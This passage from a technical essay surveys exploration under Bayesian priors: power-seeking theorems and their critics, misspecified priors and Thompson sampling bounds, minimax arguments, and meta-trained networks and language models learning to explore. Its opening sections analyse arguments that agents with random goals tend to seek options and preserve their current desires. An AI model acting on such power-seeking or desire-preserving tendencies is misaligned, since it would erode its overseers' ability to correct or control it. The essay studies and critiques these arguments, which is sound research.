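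"Most" in these theorems counts every permutation equally, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that designers may be likelier to specify some than others. Designers usually try to choose good reward functions rather than assign numbers to states at random. The count also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Suppose the dead end contains a dial with four settings that the modeller had ignored. If the reward can depend on the dial, the agent can settle in four states in the dead end and only two in the room, so two-thirds of the permutations now favour the dead end.

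### Options without information

The theorems concern options and don't automatically extend to information, although both seem useful for almost any goal. The 2/3 is the average of the larger of two rewards, so the agent can achieve it only if it knows which is larger. If each place reveals its reward only after the agent has settled there for good, the agent's average reward with two places is 1/2, the same as with one.

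Turner and colleagues leave environments that the agent can't fully observe to future work. Converting such an environment into a Bayes-adaptive MDP doesn't solve the problem, because the MDP's states include the agent's history. Permuting rewards among those states would produce tasks such as "stand by the box without having read the label". Most such rewards might favour some action, but they aren't the rewards anyone meant to average over.

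Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses decision theory to ask what an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to do. He finds that such an agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. A small example shows how the first and last biases work. An agent can settle in room A, settle in room B, or go down a passage. Its value for each room is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and it knows these values.

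| What lies at the end of the passage | Share of reward functions for which the passage is best |
|---|---|
| One room | 1/3 |
| Two rooms, with chance deciding which the agent enters | 7/24, or about 0.29 |
| Two rooms, with the agent free to choose | 1/2 |

Chance makes the passage less attractive because it averages the values of the two rooms. An average of two random values is less often extreme than a single value, so it is less often the best of the three options. The two biases can also conflict. In an online discussion of an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow says that an action that leads to more choices is part of more plans but may make the outcome harder to predict, and that he doesn't know which effect would be stronger in a given case.

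Information can move the agent from the situation in the table's second row to the one in the third. Suppose the passage ends at two unmarked doors, one leading to room C and the other to room D, and the agent can't turn back after opening one. A sign at the entrance shows which door leads to which room. Averaged over all reward functions, the agent expects 0.729 without the sign and 0.8 with it, so the sign raises the average by 0.071.

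But the sign only helps when C or D is the agent's favourite among the four rooms, which is the case for half of the reward functions. For the other half, the agent goes to A or B whether or not it reads the sign. If there is any penalty for reading the sign, not reading it is therefore optimal for more than half of the reward functions. With a penalty of 0.05, reading the sign still raises the average reward over all reward functions, so a designer who must decide before learning the reward should have the agent read it, but an agent that knows its own reward will usually do better not to. Turner and colleagues note that, similarly, an action in their own theory can increase power, which is an average, and still be a detour for most reward functions.

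The value of 0.071 also depends on the distribution of rewards. Gallow thinks critics should object to the way he spreads probabilities over desires, but he asks them to propose an alternative. Readers of the draft replied that agents value similar outcomes similarly, so the values shouldn't be independent. In the example, if the agent values C and D exactly alike, the sign is worth nothing and all three rows of the table become 1/3. Gallow's request for an alternative is fair, but meeting it requires a more realistic prior over rewards.

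Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, objects to a different step. In his statement of instrumental convergence, Nick Bostrom argues that because certain things would help with a wide range of goals, many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad separates the two claims, because such things could be widely useful without many agents being likely to pursue them. One reason is that real agents are not optimal, though Turner and Tadepalli have since extended the counting argument to some kinds of non-optimal decision-maker. Their argument still concerns which outcomes an agent tends to bring about when someone changes its goal. Changing the goal can only steer an agent towards outcomes it is able to find, and DQN couldn't find its way out of the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*.

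## What a wrong or very broad prior costs

A designer who writes down a prior over tasks will get it at least slightly wrong. The Bayesian view would have little practical use if small mistakes in the prior caused large losses, or if a prior broad enough to avoid mistakes gave almost no guarantee of performance.

### A slightly wrong prior

The total variation distance between two priors is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of tasks. Suppose the true prior is *p*, the designer uses *q*, the distance between them is *d*, and the return always lies between 0 and *H*. Switching from *p* to *q* changes the expected return of any fixed policy by at most *dH*, because the switch moves a share *d* of the probability between tasks, and the policy's expected returns on any two tasks differ by at most *H*.

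Let A be the Bayes-optimal policy for *p* and B the one for *q*, and write *V*(B, *p*) for the expected return of B under *p*. Then

*V*(B, *p*) ≥ *V*(B, *q*) − *dH* ≥ *V*(A, *q*) − *dH* ≥ *V*(A, *p*) − 2*dH*

The middle step holds because no policy beats B under *q*. Using the wrong prior therefore loses at most 2*dH*.

Suppose the owner of the closed room wants the box with probability 0.6, but the designer puts the probability at 0.49. The distance is 0.11, so the robot loses at most 0.22. It reads the plate and succeeds with probability 0.7. Reading the label would have given it 0.8, so the actual loss is 0.1. The robot's choice of notice flips at a probability of ½, but its expected return doesn't jump, because the two notices are equally good at that point.

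The bound is uninformative for large mistakes. If the designer believes 0.2 and the true value is 0.8, the actual loss is 0.3, but the bound is 1.2, which is more than the robot could lose.

Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, prove a bound of the same form, though twice as large, for an agent that estimates the prior from a sample of training tasks. If *k* numbers describe a task and the prior is smooth, the error in the estimated prior shrinks roughly as *n*^(−1/(*k* + 2)) with *n* training tasks. Halving the error therefore takes 8 times as many tasks when *k* is 1, as when tasks differ only in where the goal lies on a semicircle, and about 4,000 times as many when *k* is 10. A table of transition probabilities for 100 states and 4 actions has 40,000 entries, so no feasible sample would be enough to estimate a prior over such tables.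 Rimon and colleagues get much better results when the tasks vary in only a few ways, but the designer then relies on that assumption.

### Thompson sampling with the wrong prior

The 2*dH* bound covers agents that compute the Bayes-optimal policy, which few can do. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, study Thompson sampling instead. In a bandit problem with *H* pulls and expected rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the expected total reward with the wrong prior differs from that with the right one by at most

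2*dH*²

At each pull, sampling from the wrong posterior changes the agent's action with an average probability of at most 2*d*. The probability that this changes a run of *H* pulls is therefore at most 2*dH*, and a changed run can lose up to *H* in reward.

With ten pulls and a distance of 0.01, the limit on Thompson sampling's loss is 2 units of reward, compared with 0.2 for a Bayes-optimal agent. The extra factor of *H* can't be removed by a better proof, because Simchowitz and colleagues construct priors for which Thompson sampling loses about *dH*²/2 when there are many more arms than pulls and *d* is small. A Bayes-optimal agent avoids the extra factor because it picks the best policy for its own prior, which is nearly the best for a nearby prior, whereas Thompson sampling doesn't maximise return under either.

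Some other ways of using a prior have no such guarantee. For example, an agent might always pull a certain arm if its prior gives that arm any chance of being best. Raising that chance from zero to one in a billion would then change everything the agent does.

The comparison is also limited to Thompson sampling with the correct prior, which may itself explore badly. Simchowitz and colleagues show this with an example that has 20 arms, 16 possible tasks and ten pulls. Each task has a different best arm. The other four arms never give large rewards but can help identify the task. The first four tasks have a combined probability of 0.9, and pulling the first of the identifying arms almost always reveals which of those tasks the agent faces.

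Thompson sampling never pulls an identifying arm, even with the correct prior, just as it never reads a notice in the closed room. An agent that looks one step ahead does. With the correct prior, it nearly always starts with the first identifying arm, which is usually the informative one. With a uniform prior, it starts with each of the four equally often, so it picks the first only a quarter of the time. The two priors are 0.65 apart, so neither bound rules out a large loss.

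In another of their experiments, the arms came in two groups of three with strongly correlated rewards. An agent that learned only each arm's average reward from earlier episodes levelled off well below an agent with the correct prior. An agent that also learned the correlations came close to the correct-prior agent after 5,000 episodes of random exploration. Knowing the average rewards is therefore not enough if the agent doesn't know which arms give information about which others.

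### A prior spread over many families of tasks

A designer who is afraid of leaving out the true task can mix many priors together. Suppose the mixture gives a family of tasks weight *w*. Regret is never negative on any task, so the average regret under the mixture is at least *w* times the regret on the family, which gives

regret on the family ≤ average regret under the mixture / *w*

In the room example, the robot that reads the label has an average regret of 0.1, and the heating tasks have a weight of 0.2. Its regret on those tasks can therefore be at most 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, and it is exactly 0.5. With a thousand equally weighted families, *w* is 1/1,000, so the bound on each family's regret is a thousand times the average regret. The 2*dH* bound doesn't help either, because the distance between the mixture and any one of a thousand separate families is 0.999.

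An equally broad prior harms a sequence predictor much less. The predictor's mixture gives every sequence at least a thousandth of the probability the right family would have given it, so it loses at most log₂ 1,000 bits (about 10) over its lifetime. An exploring agent's loss has no comparable limit, as the dogmatic prior shows.

A long horizon can make up for a small prior weight in bandit problems. In *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, Bubeck and Liu (2013) prove that with *K* arms and *n* pulls, Thompson sampling has a total regret, averaged over the prior, of at most 14√(*nK*) for any prior, if that prior is correct. With two arms, this guarantees an average regret below 0.1 per pull after 39,200 pulls. Dividing the bound by a weight of 1/1,000 makes it 1,000 times larger, so the same guarantee requires a million times as many pulls, or about 39 billion.

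A small weight can increase regret less than this calculation suggests. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) analyzes the case of two arms and two possible models of the rewards. If the true model has a small prior probability *p*, the worst-case regret after *T* pulls grows as √(*T*/*p*), provided that no single reward is too informative. A probability of 1/1,000 then multiplies the regret by about 32 instead of 1,000. Liu and Li conjecture that this milder dependence also holds with more models. If *p* is close to 1, regret grows as √((1 − *p*)*T*), so at 0.99 it is about a tenth of √*T*, ignoring constants.

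In the hard case for a small *p*, one arm gives an average reward of ½ under both models, so only the other arm can provide evidence about which model is true. Thompson sampling pulls that arm with the probability it currently assigns to the arm being best, which at first is one in a thousand. An agent that is too confident in the wrong model therefore learns slowly, because it seldom pulls the arm that would correct it.

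If the weight is too small for the length of the run, the agent may never make the test. In an example from *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024), safe arms yield ½, and there is a fair chance that some risky arm yields ¾. The agent's prior gives each risky arm only a 1/*T*² probability of yielding ¾, where *T* is the number of pulls. With ten risky arms and 1,000 pulls, the agent has at most a 1% chance of ever trying one. Whenever a good risky arm exists, the agent loses about ¼ per pull. A longer run doesn't reduce this loss per pull if the weight shrinks to match.

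*Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) explains that the usual worst-case guarantees for Thompson sampling don't contradict this because they assume a diffuse prior, which makes the agent try every arm often enough. A prior that is too broad delays the agent, but one that is too narrow can stop it from finding its mistake. In *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (2025), the agent starts with a default prior, estimates a better one from its first tasks, and then widens the estimated spread.

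### Where one broad prior is nearly enough

For ordinary bandit problems, a single broad prior can work well on almost every task. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) studies an agent choosing among arms with normally distributed rewards of variance 1. The agent has a flat prior, which treats all possible mean rewards as equally likely. It pulls each arm once, then always pulls the arm with the highest Gittins index for the number of pulls left.

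Lattimore doesn't average over the prior. He proves that for any set of means, the regret is at most a constant times

√(*Kn* log *n*)

plus a constant times the sum of the gaps between the best arm and each of the others, which covers the opening pulls. No strategy can guarantee less than a multiple of √(*Kn*), so the Gittins strategy falls short of the best possible growth only by a factor of √(log *n*), which is about 3 for 10,000 pulls. On any fixed set of arms, its regret grows only as log *n*. An agent with a prior can therefore come with nearly the same guarantee as one designed for the worst case.

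The Gittins strategy isn't exactly Bayes-optimal when the number of pulls is limited. Lattimore proves the same guarantees for the Bayes-optimal strategy, but only for two arms.

Other priors also work in the long run. Lattimore proves that the regret of the Gittins strategy grows at the best possible rate, up to a constant factor, under any independent normal priors that leave the means uncertain. Kaufmann (2016), in *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*, analyses Bayes-UCB, a strategy that gives each arm an optimistic estimate from the upper end of its posterior and makes that estimate more optimistic over time. She proves that a slight variant eventually pulls each inferior arm as rarely as any good strategy can, for a large family of reward distributions and any prior with positive density at every possible mean.

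A dogmatic prior can't do its damage in these problems, because pulling one arm doesn't ruin the others. The agents also have reasons to keep testing, since Lattimore's agent values information more when it has more pulls left and Kaufmann's becomes steadily more optimistic. The Bayes-optimal caterpillar has neither reason, because it discounts the future at a fixed rate. Long-run results are also of limited use to an agent with few choices to make, such as Simchowitz and colleagues' example of a news site that can recommend only a few articles before a new reader leaves.

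### Undominated strategies and priors

Lattimore's result derives a worst-case guarantee from a prior. Two older theorems start with strategies defined without a prior and arrive at priors that would justify them.

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald studied undominated, or Pareto optimal, strategies. A strategy is undominated if no other strategy does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. In the closed room, reading the label has a success rate of 1 for box requests and ½ for heating requests, reading the plate has ½ and 1, and the coin toss has ¾ for both. All three dominate reading nothing, which has ½ for both.

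If there are finitely many tasks and the agent may choose at random among policies, the results it can achieve form a convex set with one dimension per task. An undominated policy's results lie on the edge of this set, so a flat surface touches the set there without cutting through it. The surface's slope gives each task a weight of zero or more. Scaled to add up to 1, these weights form a prior under which the policy has the highest average return. In the room, reading the label is Bayes-optimal for any prior that gives box requests a probability of at least ½, and the coin toss is Bayes-optimal when both requests are equally likely.

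With infinitely many tasks, the theorem needs further technical conditions, and some undominated strategies are only limits of Bayesian ones. For example, when estimates of a normal distribution's mean are judged by squared error, no other estimate dominates the average of the observations. But the average isn't Bayes-optimal for any prior that is a genuine probability distribution. Bayesian estimates approach it as the prior becomes wider, and the flat prior in Lattimore's strategy is a limit of the same kind.

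Being undominated is a weak recommendation. A strategy can be undominated even if it is excellent on one strange task and poor on all others, and when the tasks include all computable environments, every strategy is undominated. So although Wald's theorem shows that a good strategy has a matching prior, that prior may be absurd.

### The minimax theorem

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 concerns strategies that are best in the worst case. Applied to regret, it states that

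min over policies of (max over tasks of regret) = max over priors of (min over policies of average regret)

On the left-hand side, the agent picks a policy and then faces the worst task for that policy. On the right-hand side, an opponent first picks a prior, and the agent replies with the Bayes-optimal policy for it. The prior that maximises the right-hand side is the least favourable prior, and the policy with the best worst case is Bayes-optimal for that prior.

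The left side is never smaller than the right, because a policy's worst result is at least as bad as its average. This half is the basis of Yao's minimax principle, which *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (Hartline and Johnsen, 2021) uses to find the limits of algorithms that don't know how their inputs arise. In one example, a seller names a price to a buyer whose value for the item is between 1 and *h*. An opponent can choose a distribution of values under which the buyer accepts a price of *x* with probability 1/*x*, so every price earns 1 on average. A seller who knew each buyer's value would earn 1 + ln *h*, which is about 7.9 when *h* is 1,000. So no pricing rule can guarantee more than about an eighth of what the informed seller earns.

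Equality holds if there are finitely many tasks and finitely many deterministic policies, and the agent can choose among those policies at random. An agent with a limited number of steps, actions and observations has finitely many deterministic policies. Equality also holds in many infinite problems where regret varies continuously and the sets of policies and priors are suitably closed and bounded. Otherwise it can fail. For example, if two players each name a whole number and the larger one wins, then for any strategy one player fixes in advance, the other can win almost every time by naming a large enough number.

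Whatever the prior, Thompson sampling that uses it has an average regret of at most 14√(*nK*). Where the theorem applies, this implies that some single strategy achieves the same bound on every bandit without being given a prior. Bubeck and Liu also found a prior under which every algorithm has an average regret of at least √(*nK*)/20, so no agent can guarantee a lower regret than that, whether or not it uses a prior.

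### A goal in one of two regions

Suppose a goal lies in region A with probability 0.9 and in region B with probability 0.1. At each draw, an agent searches one region, choosing A with a fixed frequency *f* and B with frequency 1 − *f*, and it finds the goal if it picks the right one. If the goal is in A, the agent needs 1/*f* draws on average, so the overall average is

0.9/*f* + 0.1/(1 − *f*)

Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, solve the general problem and find that the best frequencies are proportional to the square roots of the probabilities. The square roots of 0.9 and 0.1 are in the ratio 3 to 1, so the agent should search A three-quarters of the time.

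| Frequencies for A and B | Draws if the goal is in A | Draws if the goal is in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | Never finds it | Infinite |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.11 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 1.33 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Sampling options in proportion to their prior probabilities is no better on average than ignoring the probabilities. *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) makes this point about security screening. Press explains in the abstract, reproduced in *More Research on the Effectiveness of Terrorist Profiling* (Schneier, 2010), that screening people in proportion to their prior probability wastes effort checking the same innocent people repeatedly. Sampling in proportion to the square root of the prior probability is the best compromise.

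Equal frequencies have the best worst case and are also Bayes-optimal for the least favourable prior. If the goal is in A with probability *p*, finding it with the best fixed frequencies takes an average of (√*p* + √(1 − *p*))² draws. This is highest at *p* = ½, where it equals 2 and the best frequencies are equal. When the probabilities are in fact 0.9 and 0.1, using the broad prior takes 0.4 more draws on average than using the correct one, but 2 fewer when the goal is in B.

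All this assumes the agent can't remember where it has looked. An agent with a memory would search A and then B, and need only 1.1 draws on average.

The first row of the table shows why the 2*dH* bound requires a limit on what the agent can lose. Suppose the goal is in A with probability 0.99 and the designer rounds this up to 1. The two priors are only 0.01 apart, but the agent never searches B, so the expected number of draws is infinite.

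### Holding a prior and fitting one

A Bayesian may conclude from these theorems that worst-case explorers have an unstated prior. On this view, the agent that searches both regions equally often believes that the goal is equally likely to be in either.

The two-region example supports the weaker conclusion that any positive search frequencies are Bayes-optimal for some prior, one proportional to their squares. An agent that searches A 90% of the time therefore behaves optimally for a prior of 0.988 on A. But its designer may have chosen 0.9 because they put the probability of A at 0.9 and didn't know the square-root rule. The agent's behaviour would then be optimal for a prior that the designer doesn't hold.

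The same behaviour can also fit an explanation without a prior. Eysenbach and Levine study maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which an agent earns a bonus for varying its actions. If one action has a reward of 2 and another has a reward of 1, the agent chooses the better action 73% of the time. This is the best way to search for a goal that the better action reaches with probability 0.88. It is also the best defence against an opponent who may alter the rewards within certain limits, so watching the agent can't settle which of the two problems it is solving.

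Changing the payoffs can help to distinguish a prior that the robot believes from one that only describes its behaviour. When success with the heating and success with the box are each worth 1, a robot that minimises its worst-case regret reads each notice half the time, which fits a prior of 0.5 on box requests. Suppose success with the heating becomes worth 3. The robot now reads the label a quarter of the time and the plate otherwise, which keeps its expected regret at 0.375 for either request. The least favourable prior moves to 0.75 on box requests. The new payoffs don't make the owner more likely to want the box, so it would be strange to call 0.75 the robot's belief.

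A prior that puts probability 0.75 on box requests doesn't determine what the robot does, because reading either notice then has the same average regret. A Bayesian with that prior could always read the label. Only concern for the worst case explains why the robot randomises and in what proportions.

The theorems therefore show that, under the stated conditions, a Bayesian can describe a good worst-case explorer with a prior, but they do not show that the explorer or its designer holds that prior. For example, the proofs of the reward-free guarantees never assign a probability to any reward.

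Searching both places equally takes fewer draws on average than searching with frequencies of 0.75 and 0.25 when the probability that the goal is in A is below 0.75, and more draws when it is above. A designer who has no idea where the goal is can reasonably search equally. If the goal has been in A on 90 of the last 100 occasions, searching equally would take an average of 0.4 more draws per search at that rate, but would protect the designer if the goal began to appear in A less often.

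## What trained networks show

A designer can let a set of practice tasks supply the prior. In meta-training, a network with memory practises on many tasks until it can learn a new one within a single run. The designer never has to write down a probability, but how often each task comes up in practice shapes how the network explores.

### How practice tasks become a prior

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why this happens. At the start of each practice run, the training program draws a task θ with probability *P*(θ) and doesn't reveal it to the network. The network's memory starts blank, and the network acts for a fixed number of steps. The program then adjusts the network's weights to raise its average return, which is

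Σ over θ of *P*(θ) · E[return in θ]

A network that reaches the maximum is therefore Bayes-optimal, with the distribution of practice tasks as its prior. In effect it has solved the Bayes-adaptive MDP, although training never applies Bayes' rule. The weights stay fixed after training, so the network must store everything it learns about a new task in its memory.

In the simplest case, a network learns to predict coin tosses. Each practice run uses a new coin, and every probability of heads is equally likely. Coins that favour heads are more likely to start with heads, so in two-thirds of the runs that start with heads, the next toss is heads too. The network isn't told the coin's bias, so after one head its best prediction for the probability of another is 2/3, the same as a Bayesian with a Beta(1, 1) prior would give. Ortega and colleagues trained a network with 20 memory cells on 100,000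 runs of ten tosses. When plotted, its memory states formed nearly the same grid as those of a program that counts heads and tails.

The practice distribution also shapes exploration. In the two-pull example with a known arm that pays 0.6, a network that practises on unknown arms drawn from Beta(0.1, 0.1) learns to try the unknown arm, while one that practises on Beta(10, 10) learns to stay with the known arm. If the two networks swapped tasks, the first would average a total of 1.06 over the two pulls instead of the 1.2 available from staying with the known arm, and the second would average 1.2 instead of the 1.258 available from trying the unknown arm first.

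The result depends on training the network to maximise return. Ortega and colleagues show that a network learns Thompson sampling instead if it is trained to imitate experts who already know each task. Such a network would therefore never read the label in the closed room.

Meta-training also needs its own source of exploration, without which it may never produce a policy that explores well. A network can't learn that reading the label helps unless it sometimes reads the label during training. Ortega and colleagues start with random actions and gradually reduce the randomness. The blog post *Emergent Exploration* distinguishes this exploration, which designers build into training, from the exploration done by the finished policy.

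### Networks compared with exact Bayesian agents

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the argument on fourteen tasks with known solutions. In ten, the network predicted the next in a series of random draws, such as coin tosses or normally distributed numbers. The other four were two-armed bandits, two with yes-or-no rewards and two with normally distributed ones. Each run lasted 20 steps.

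The networks used an LSTM, which takes inputs one at a time and carries a memory from step to step. Each layer had 32 units for the prediction tasks and 256 for the bandits. Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks for each task. Training took 10 million steps for prediction and 100 million for bandits.

The comparison between the trained networks and the Bayesian agents covered 500 runs. For prediction tasks, the measure was the KL divergence between the network's forecast and the exact one, summed over all steps. For bandits, it was average total reward, because several policies can be equally good. By both measures, the networks were almost indistinguishable from the Bayesian agents. The ten networks for each task started from different random weights and ended up behaving alike. The networks also stayed close to the exact solution when runs lasted 30 steps, ten more than in training.

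A network could produce the right actions by a different calculation from a Bayesian agent's, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared the two agents' internal states. A Bayesian agent playing a two-armed bandit with yes-or-no rewards needs to remember only four numbers, the successes and failures for each arm. The bandit networks' memories held 512 numbers. The researchers reduced each memory to as many dimensions as the Bayesian agent needed, between two and four, and trained a second network to translate between the two agents' states. They then checked whether a translated state led to the right output.

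Translating the network's states into the Bayesian agent's states worked very well, but the reverse sometimes gave wrong outputs, probably because the networks store more information than they need. A Bayesian agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, while a network may store the two differently. A translator can ignore the order of the tosses in the network's state, but can't recover it from the Bayesian agent's state, which doesn't include it.

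Some of the internal evidence is weaker than it looks. Two to four dimensions captured 88% to 97% of the variation in the trained networks' memories, but 93% to 98% before training. In the bandit tasks, the memories of untrained networks could often be mapped well to Bayesian states too, because a large random network already gives each history its own memory state. The agreement in outputs is better evidence that training produced something like a Bayesian calculation.

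In the bandit comparison, the networks matched a Bayesian agent that chose arms by their Gittins indices. This strategy is very good, but not necessarily the best when each run has only 20 steps.

The test bandits had new payout probabilities drawn from the training distribution. Only the rewards changed, since these bandits have no other dynamics. Mikulik and colleagues conclude that training leads to Bayes-optimal behaviour when the network can represent the optimal policy and training converges to it. They warn that either condition may fail in more complex tasks. In their tests, networks given only the last few steps as input often did much worse.

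### What training leaves open

A task that never occurs in training adds nothing to the average return. So two networks that act alike after every history that can occur in training get the same score, even if they act differently after other histories. Ortega and colleagues note that a network's response to inputs that did not occur in training depends on how it happens to generalise.

A network trained in closed rooms whose owners always want the box could learn to read either the label or whichever notice is relevant to the request. Both policies succeed in every training room, so the training score favours neither. If an owner then asks for heat, the first policy succeeds half the time and the second always succeeds.

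Adding heating requests to the practice set would let training distinguish the two policies, if those requests were common enough. If one request in a thousand is for heat, the better policy raises the average return by only 0.0005, which imperfect training could easily miss. Even if both kinds of request are common, the practice set doesn't determine what the network will do when an owner wants something else. An explicit prior can also omit tasks, but its designer can at least check which ones.

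Designers can also change the task weights during training. Ortega and colleagues suggest making each task's frequency depend on how well the network does on it, to train agents that are more careful about risk. Training more often on the tasks with the highest regret would move the training distribution towards the least favourable prior.

The theory guarantees good average performance only on the practice distribution. Success on other tasks depends on the network and on what those tasks have in common with the practice tasks, so whether broad practice leads to good exploration under unfamiliar rewards is an empirical question.

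### Learned curiosity

Some researchers have trained the drive to explore. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) describes an outer training process that adjusts an agent's intrinsic reward over many lifetimes, so that agents learning from this reward do well on a distribution of tasks. Curiosity emerged in the learned rewards when it helped with those tasks. The Bayesian view would predict this, because it derives curiosity from the task distribution instead of assuming it from the start.

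The learned rewards also still worked for agents with different sets of actions and different learning algorithms, while transferred policies failed. A policy specifies which actions to take, so it is of little use to an agent with other actions, but a reward for reaching unfamiliar places can still guide that agent. The new actions changed the dynamics from the agent's point of view, but the test didn't include a new kind of outside goal.

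In *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021) trained agents to explore many environments without any outside goal. They then gave the agents tasks in new environments, so both the dynamics and the rewards were new at test. Their method encourages an agent to visit places it hasn't seen and to seek out objects that are interesting in themselves. They report that it explored more consistently than the alternatives across several pairs of training and test environments.

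This is better evidence for a general drive, since the agents practised without a task. But preferring objects amounts to guessing that later tasks will involve them. A robot with this preference would be well prepared to open a box but poorly prepared to find the warmest corner of a room.

### Exploration under a greedy objective

If exploration comes from the task distribution, it should disappear when the tasks give no reason to explore. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tried to show this by removing the reasons one at a time. They proposed that an agent needs no exploration bonus if its task lasts long enough for it to reuse information, it can remember what happened, and its training credits actions for later rewards.

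Rentschler and Roberts trained Llama 3.2, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to estimate the value of each action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards. It played a three-armed bandit and Frozen Lake, a grid game in which the player looks for a goal while avoiding holes. Each bandit or grid stayed the same for a random number of rounds before a new one replaced it. The table gives average rewards, scaled so that random play scores 0 and play with perfect knowledge scores 1.

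| Average rounds before the task changes | Trained model, bandit | Thompson sampling, bandit | Trained model, Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.07 | −0.05 |

Shortening the model's memory had a similar effect. In Frozen Lake, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.12 when the model could see 256 units of text instead of 1,024, and to zero at 64. In the bandit, where each round takes up less text, the score collapsed only at 32.

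These results show that the model learned to use information without any bonus for seeking it, but not that it stopped seeking information when there was no use for it. If the bandit changes after every round, every arm has the same expected reward and every strategy scores zero on average, including one that keeps testing unfamiliar arms. To find out whether the model had stopped, Rentschler and Roberts would have to count how often it tested unfamiliar arms.

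Removing credit for later rounds left the bandit model's performance about the same but lowered the Frozen Lake model's score from 0.67 to 0.41. The bandit model's choices also varied across repeated trials at first and became more uniform with experience. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the model was approximating Thompson sampling by producing something like random draws from its estimates, though they say this mechanism is not theoretically established. A simpler possibility is that the model was purely greedy. Each trial began with a different random record in its memory, so a greedy model's choices might also differ at first and converge as evidence accumulated.

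All the training data came from uniformly random actions, which also helped the greedy objective because the model didn't have to discover informative actions itself. At test, the bandits had new payout probabilities and Frozen Lake had new grids, but both came from the same generators as in training. The aim in Frozen Lake was still to reach the goal quickly.

### Language models in unfamiliar games

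*Can large language models explore in-context?* (Krishnamurthy et al., 2024) reported that language models of the time explored poorly even in simple bandits unless they had substantial help. Other researchers then improved such models by training them on examples from a standard bandit algorithm. This method requires a good algorithm for each kind of task, and no such algorithm is known for most tasks.

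In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked whether practice on some games would improve exploration in others. They used ten groups of text tasks, including twenty questions, Wordle, Battleship, a murder mystery and a bandit problem. In nearly every group, the player must uncover hidden information within a limited number of turns.

Tajwar and colleagues trained Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, on its own attempts at a set of tasks. The model usually played each training task 20 times, with enough randomness to vary its attempts. The researchers paired the attempt that succeeded in the fewest turns with a worse one, and trained the model to make the better attempt more likely. With about 22,500 attempts, this training raised the average success rate across the ten task groups by 47% of its original value.

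To test for transfer, Tajwar and colleagues left one group of tasks out of training and then tested the model on it. In the bandit task, the model had 20 pulls and then had to name the best arm. Training only on other groups raised its success rate from 42.25% to 62.25%. The model also improved on the other left-out groups whose results Tajwar and colleagues highlight, though hardly at all on Mastermind. They don't expect transfer to every new group, and say training might make the model worse at some.

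Each group has its own rules and goal, so both the dynamics and the rewards were new in these tests. This makes the result stronger evidence of general exploration than a test on new bandits of a familiar kind would be. But the bandit figure comes from a single test task. In games where a program gives the feedback, Tajwar and colleagues counted badly formatted answers as failures, so part of the gain might come from better formatting. The trained model also needed fewer turns, which suggests that its questions and guesses improved too.

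The model may have carried over a strategy for finding hidden answers, such as choosing questions that rule out many possibilities. This would help in any of the ten groups, but it isn't a drive to learn for its own sake. Tajwar and colleagues say they want the model to gather only the information a task requires, and they reward it for finishing quickly. Their title uses "curious" in this narrower sense.

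The model also had assumptions from before the practice games, because it had already learned from a huge amount of text what cities, words and murder mysteries are like. The distribution of practice tasks therefore adjusts a language model's existing expectations, which nobody wrote down, and a few thousand examples are unlikely to replace them.

### Practising over several attempts

In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a direct reason to explore by letting it try the same task up to three times. After a failure, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong and starts again from the same position, with its earlier attempts and reflections in view. If *gₙ* is the return from attempt *n*, training credits the start of that attempt with

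*gₙ* + 0.6*gₙ₊₁* + 0.36*gₙ₊₂*

leaving out any attempts that don't take place. A failed attempt can therefore earn credit if it leads to a success later. Ordinary reinforcement learning counts only *gₙ*.

Jiang and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and gave both training methods the same number of attempts per update. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by each, and by the strongest ordinary method for comparison. In Sokoban the player pushes boxes to marked places, in MineSweeper it works out where mines are hidden, and in Webshop it looks for a product that fits a description.

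| Task | Ordinary training, first attempt | Training across attempts, first attempt | Ordinary training, within three attempts | Training across attempts, within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

In MineSweeper and Webshop, the model trained across attempts did worse than the ordinary model at first and better later, as one would expect of an agent that gives up some immediate success for information. Which model is better depends on how much a delayed success is worth. If each extra attempt multiplies the value of a success by some factor, the model trained across attempts does better on MineSweeper when that factor is above about 0.36. With the factor of 0.6 used in training, it scores 0.60 and the ordinary model 0.54. If only the first attempt counts, it scores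 0.44 and the ordinary model 0.52.

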